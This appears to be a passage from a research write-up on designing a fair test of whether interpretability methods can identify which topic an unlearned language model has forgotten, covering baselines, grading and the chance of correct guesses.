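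*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a collection of models with much of the structure needed for a naming test. It has 103 fine-tuned models, each with a counterpart trained without the forget set, and 287 unlearned versions. Each fine-tuned model that covers a single language has three unlearned versions, made with RMU, GradDiff and SimNPO (a variant of NPO). But the collection is organised by language, and a naming test needs models that lost different topics. The models had also only just learned the material through fine-tuning, and removing it may leave a different trace from removing something learned in original training.

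The investigator must not know the answer, and a separate grader should compare its answer with the truth. Szablewski and colleagues did this for the oracle and steering. They also checked how often their graders accepted answers about the wrong models. The submarine grader accepted up to 6.4 percent of answers about models with a preference for Italian food, nearly all because of a single prompt about a dystopian future with intelligent machines. In a test of unlearning, comparing every answer with every topic would show how easily vague answers such as "fiction" pass. The investigator should also give only one final answer per model, to avoid the flaw in MNEME's score, which never falls when a method names more subjects.

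A black-box baseline should have the same number of prompts but no access to activations. *Pando* (2026), a test of interpretability methods, shows why this comparison matters. One of its experiments mixed general text into the training of models that make car-buying decisions. Most agents with access to the models' internals performed about as well as an agent that saw only samples. An agent with a gradient-based tool did better, averaging 86 to 88 percent accuracy with or without the general text.

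The rival may be particularly strong on unlearned models, which often produce gibberish or refusals when asked about the removed topic. If the rival knows the candidate topics, it can ask about each one. To test whether activations help without such a list, the experimenters should reveal the candidates only after both investigators have finished collecting evidence.

Finally, the test needs a guesser that sees no evidence, which could be the same language model as the investigator, told only that a developer removed a topic. Many of the public unlearned models that researchers study had either Harry Potter or hazardous knowledge removed, and a language model may well know this. An investigator shown meaningless tokens could then correctly guess "biological weapons".

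### How many correct answers to expect by chance

Suppose the experimenters draw the topic of each of ten pairs at random from 20 equally likely topics. A guesser has a 1 in 20 chance of being right each time. The probability of exactly *k* correct answers is

P(*k*) = C(10, *k*) · 0.05^*k* · 0.95^(10 − *k*)

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* answers are correct. This gives 59.9 percent for no correct answers, 31.5 percent for one and 7.5 percent for two. Three or more correct answers therefore happen by chance only about 1.2 percent of the time, so three out of ten would already be decent evidence that the investigator can name topics.

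If some topics are much more common than others, the guesser can name the most common one every time. The table shows what happens as that topic's share grows.

| Share of the most common topic | Chance of three or more correct | Correct answers needed to bring chance below 2% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1.2% | 3 |
| 10% | 7% | 4 |
| 20% | 32% | 6 |
| 30% | 62% | 7 |
| 40% | 83% | 8 |

So if 40 percent of the models had forgotten Harry Potter, three correct answers would mean almost nothing.

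An uneven prior also makes weak evidence look more convincing. Suppose a token list containing "school" and "magic" is three times as likely for a model that unlearned Harry Potter as for one that unlearned something else. If Harry Potter is one of 20 equally likely topics, the list raises the odds from 1:19 to 3:19, a probability of 14 percent. If 40 percent of models unlearned Harry Potter, it raises the odds from 2:3 to 2:1, or 67 percent. An investigator who answered "Harry Potter" would usually be right in the second case, although the activations provide the same evidence in both.

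The simplest remedy is to use each topic equally often and include plenty of obscure ones. Where that isn't possible, the experimenters can compare the investigator with the guesser on the same models, ignoring those where both were right or both were wrong. If six models remain and neither is better than the other, the chance that the investigator was right on all six is (1/2)⁶, or 1.6 percent.

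The choice of layer can also distort the calculation. Szablewski and colleagues report the best of two or three layers for each model, which is reasonable for comparing training methods but too lenient for a naming test. If an investigator makes an independent random guess at each of three layers and the grader counts the best one, the chance of success per pair rises from 5 to 14 percent. The chance of getting three or more of ten pairs right by guessing is then 16 percent. The investigator therefore has to choose one layer, or combine the layers, before learning the answer.

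Szablewski and colleagues ran the oracle's investigator 240 times per model. This measures its accuracy on that model precisely but gives little evidence of how it would do on others, so repeated runs on the same pair don't count as extra pairs.

Ten pairs are also too few to rule out a moderately good method. A method that names the right topic 30 percent of the time would get fewer than three correct answers in 38 percent of ten-pair tests. With 30 pairs, the same method would get five or more correct answers in 97 percent of tests, while guessing among 20 equally likely topics would do so in 1.6 percent.
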